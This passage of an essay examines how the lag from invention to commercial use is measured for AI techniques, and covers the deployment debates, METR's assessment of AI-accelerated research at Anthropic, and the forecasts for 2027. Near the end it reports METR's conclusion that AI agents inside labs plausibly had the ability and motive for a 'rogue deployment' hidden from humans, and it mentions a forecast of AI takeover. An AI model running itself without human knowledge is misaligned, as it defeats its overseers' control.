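The measured lag for o1 is zero mostly because of when OpenAI chose to announce it. The company must have had a working version earlier, and in November 2023 the press reported on an internal OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. If that project led to o1, the lag was at least ten months. Researchers published the earlier techniques long before anyone had a product. If companies now keep techniques secret until launch, measured lags will fall to zero even if development takes as long as before.

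### How far back to start

In the last column of the table, the lags are counted from 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their demonstration of backpropagation. All four techniques rely on this procedure, which adjusts a neural network's internal settings to reduce its errors. These lags are 33 to 38 years, about as long as Lynn's average for the start of the twentieth century.

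But 1986 is a poor start date for all four, because it makes each later technique seem slower than the one before. It works better for neural networks themselves, which banks were using to read handwritten cheques by the mid-1990s, a lag of about ten years. Even this lag would be longer if measured from earlier versions of backpropagation, which date from the 1970s.

In *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), who all worked for Google or its parent company, call AI's journey from the laboratory to real-world usefulness "lengthy". That is true of AI as a field, which dates from the 1950s, but one technique within the field could still have had a lag of two years.

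A later start date has the opposite effect. In the 2017 paper on human feedback, researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the method was first applied to a language model in 2019. Diffusion models first produced images of competitive quality in 2020. Measured from these demonstrations, the lags are 2.3 years for human feedback and 2.1 years for diffusion, close to the transformer's 2.3. On these dates, the lag did not shorten between 2017 and 2022, though three cases are too few to rule out a speedup.

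### A new technique or a new kind of system

Google could add a transformer to its search engine without asking anyone to buy or learn anything. The computers, customers and business already existed, so engineers only had to show that the transformer improved results and was affordable to run. Adding it resembles the small improvements in Enos's history of oil refining, some of which reached a refinery in 3 years, compared with 24 for the basic idea.

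A new kind of system takes longer. OpenAI first sold access to a general text generator built on the transformer in June 2020, three years after the design appeared. It released ChatGPT, an assistant that ordinary people could talk to, in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer design appeared.

Self-driving cars took even longer. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by the US Defense Department. Waymo began charging passengers in the Phoenix area 13 years later, in December 2018, and the first cars still had a safety driver. A car that fails can kill someone, so a company needs far more evidence before selling rides than before reordering search results.

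The average lag for AI therefore depends on how many inventions of each kind are on the list. If most are techniques added to existing chatbots, the average will be short, but it will be a poor guide to when robots will work in hospitals.

### Deployment lag as a reason for long timelines

In 2021 Matthew Barnett argued that people who expected AI to reach some level of ability or impact soon had neglected the decades it usually takes a new technology to have a wide effect. He also thought that they overestimated how general AI systems were, and that regulation would slow deployment as it had slowed nuclear power. He expected these effects to add a few decades to their forecasts.

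One critic replied that the argument was too broad because it would apply equally to smartphones or reusable rockets, and that nothing in it justified a figure of 50 years. Another reader accepted the points about deployment and regulation but thought they added about five years to an existing forecast. Others cited the charts of adoption times to argue that inventions now spread faster. Those charts are weak evidence because the start date is defined differently for old and new technologies.

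A better reply was that AI differs from the technologies in the historical record. A company can send software across the internet in moments, and an AI able to do every part of a job could step into the existing role, much as a highly skilled immigrant can find work within weeks. Firms wouldn't need to reorganise around it the way factories did around electric motors.

That reply works only for an AI that can do the whole job. It gives no reason to expect such an AI soon, and people still have to fit weaker systems into their work. Physical work also requires machines. One reader roughly estimated what software alone could do, based on the work Americans did at home in 2020, which averaged 5.8 days a month. If AI took over all of that work in one year, productivity would rise by about 29 percent. The reader thought this unlikely, partly because much of the total was teaching children at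 home.

Barnett later moved to medium timelines, after reflecting on other questions and because the rate of recent progress had surprised him. He still expected large companies to wait for a long record of reliability before trusting an AI to run anything important. By then, the dispute was partly about which date to forecast. Someone worried about losing control of an AI needs to know when it will exist, while someone planning for unemployment needs to know when employers will use it.

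### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this view more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products and applications, and adoption, the decision to use a product. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so rapid invention need not bring rapid adoption. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades.

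In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view. Whether a model release is weak or strong is poor evidence of how quickly AI will diffuse.

According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, the essay also implies that each advance in AI will have to wait until the last one has been widely deployed, because developers need experience from real use. If so, slow adoption would slow invention too. The analysis also raises the objection that developers can improve some abilities, such as writing code, largely in the laboratory. An AI that became extremely good at those might need less outside feedback to learn the rest.

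Evidence on whether adoption sped up in 2026 is mixed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Faster adoption could explain the increase, but so could a shift in the total towards Anthropic. Todd points out that Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and that Anthropic's share of the total has been rising.

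This is a composition effect. If OpenAI's revenue always grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with a fifth of it, and 8-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with about 70 percent. Combined growth speeds up even though each company's growth rate stays the same. The acceleration lasts only if Anthropic keeps up its own rate once it has most of the revenue, and Todd leaves open whether it will.

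Revenue can also grow very fast from a small base while most people notice little. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life", mainly because it has given most people few tangible new goods. Stanford's long-running study of the field similarly concluded in November that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

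These observations are compatible with slow diffusion, but also with the early years of very fast diffusion. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* tries to estimate from economic trends when remote work will be fully automated. Its author calculates that the obvious extrapolations give about a decade, but expects the trends to slow and settles on a median of 20 years.

Narayanan (2026) later added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that the framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, researchers published evidence of such a discontinuity.

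### The forecasts for 2027

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staffing records and surveys. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included.

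METR measured how fast models' abilities improved, not how long finished models took to reach the market. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which a reader could easily take to mean that models now reach the market in half the time. Abilities could improve twice as fast while each finished model still waited just as long for testing and release.

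More frequent releases aren't evidence of a much shorter lag either. If a company releases a new version every month instead of every six months, the average time a finished technique waits for the next version falls from three months to two weeks. A technique that took two years to develop would reach customers only about 11 weeks sooner.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Progress depends on better methods as well as on more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Discovering methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that

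speed of discovery = √(labour × experimental computing)

If computing for experiments stays on its old path, a two- to threefold speed-up requires labour to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate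 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The date they extrapolate again depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. An exponential curve through the speed-ups that staff reported gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation speeds up further automation, gives February 2027 when they match it to METR's estimate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had described the same difficulty with another measure, the length of coding task that an AI can complete. Experts disagreed about how sharply that trend would bend upwards, which could lead to vastly different dates.

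These forecasters have far more evidence than three averages, and they model a cause of the acceleration. But they now infer from METR that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, and in August their most aggressive model gave that less than a 4 percent chance. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. They looked for faults in the model and reached no strong conclusion.

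In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) mainly doubts how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want them to run more experiments. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold.

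He also finds the twelvefold figure implausible. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their team's computing power, to keep the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of about 1.3-fold. The two companies may differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

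His other main objection is that AI could automate AI research and still lack the data to master work in other fields, and METR's evidence doesn't bear on this. Reactions elsewhere varied just as widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, but that many people remained sceptical.

None of the 2027 forecasts depends on the innovation lag shrinking. They concern when an AI company will have a certain ability, and the company could have it for months before selling anything. The forecasts are therefore equally strong whether Lynn's trend is real or an artefact.

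### Effects before release

Nylon had little effect until people could buy things made of it, so its first sale was a sensible end date for the lag. An AI model can have effects as soon as its developer starts using it. The gains that Anthropic's staff reported came from internal models, and faster research changes what the company can build next, even if customers never use those models.

The risks can also come before the first sale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. A regulator who waited until those models were introduced commercially would have been too late to prevent one.

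"Commercial introduction" is also ambiguous for models used internally, because it can mean either a product's first sale or a process's first ordinary use. A model that writes a company's code every day is already in use as a process, but the company may not sell it as a product for months, or ever. If it is never sold, the same model can have a lag of a few days as a process and no recorded lag as a product, because there is no date of first sale.

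Even a product's first sale can be hard to date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. Microsoft revealed the same day that the public had already been using GPT-4 for five weeks through the new chatbot in its Bing search engine.

Withholding models can also create a false trend. Suppose a company finishes a powerful model in January, uses it for research from February and never releases it. In December the company starts selling a smaller model, which it finished two weeks earlier and designed with the first model's help. A list of products would show a two-week lag and omit both the powerful model and its ten months of use in research.

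To measure these lags properly, a historian would need to know when models first worked and when staff first relied on them. Outsiders rarely get records of this. METR did see confidential evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster.
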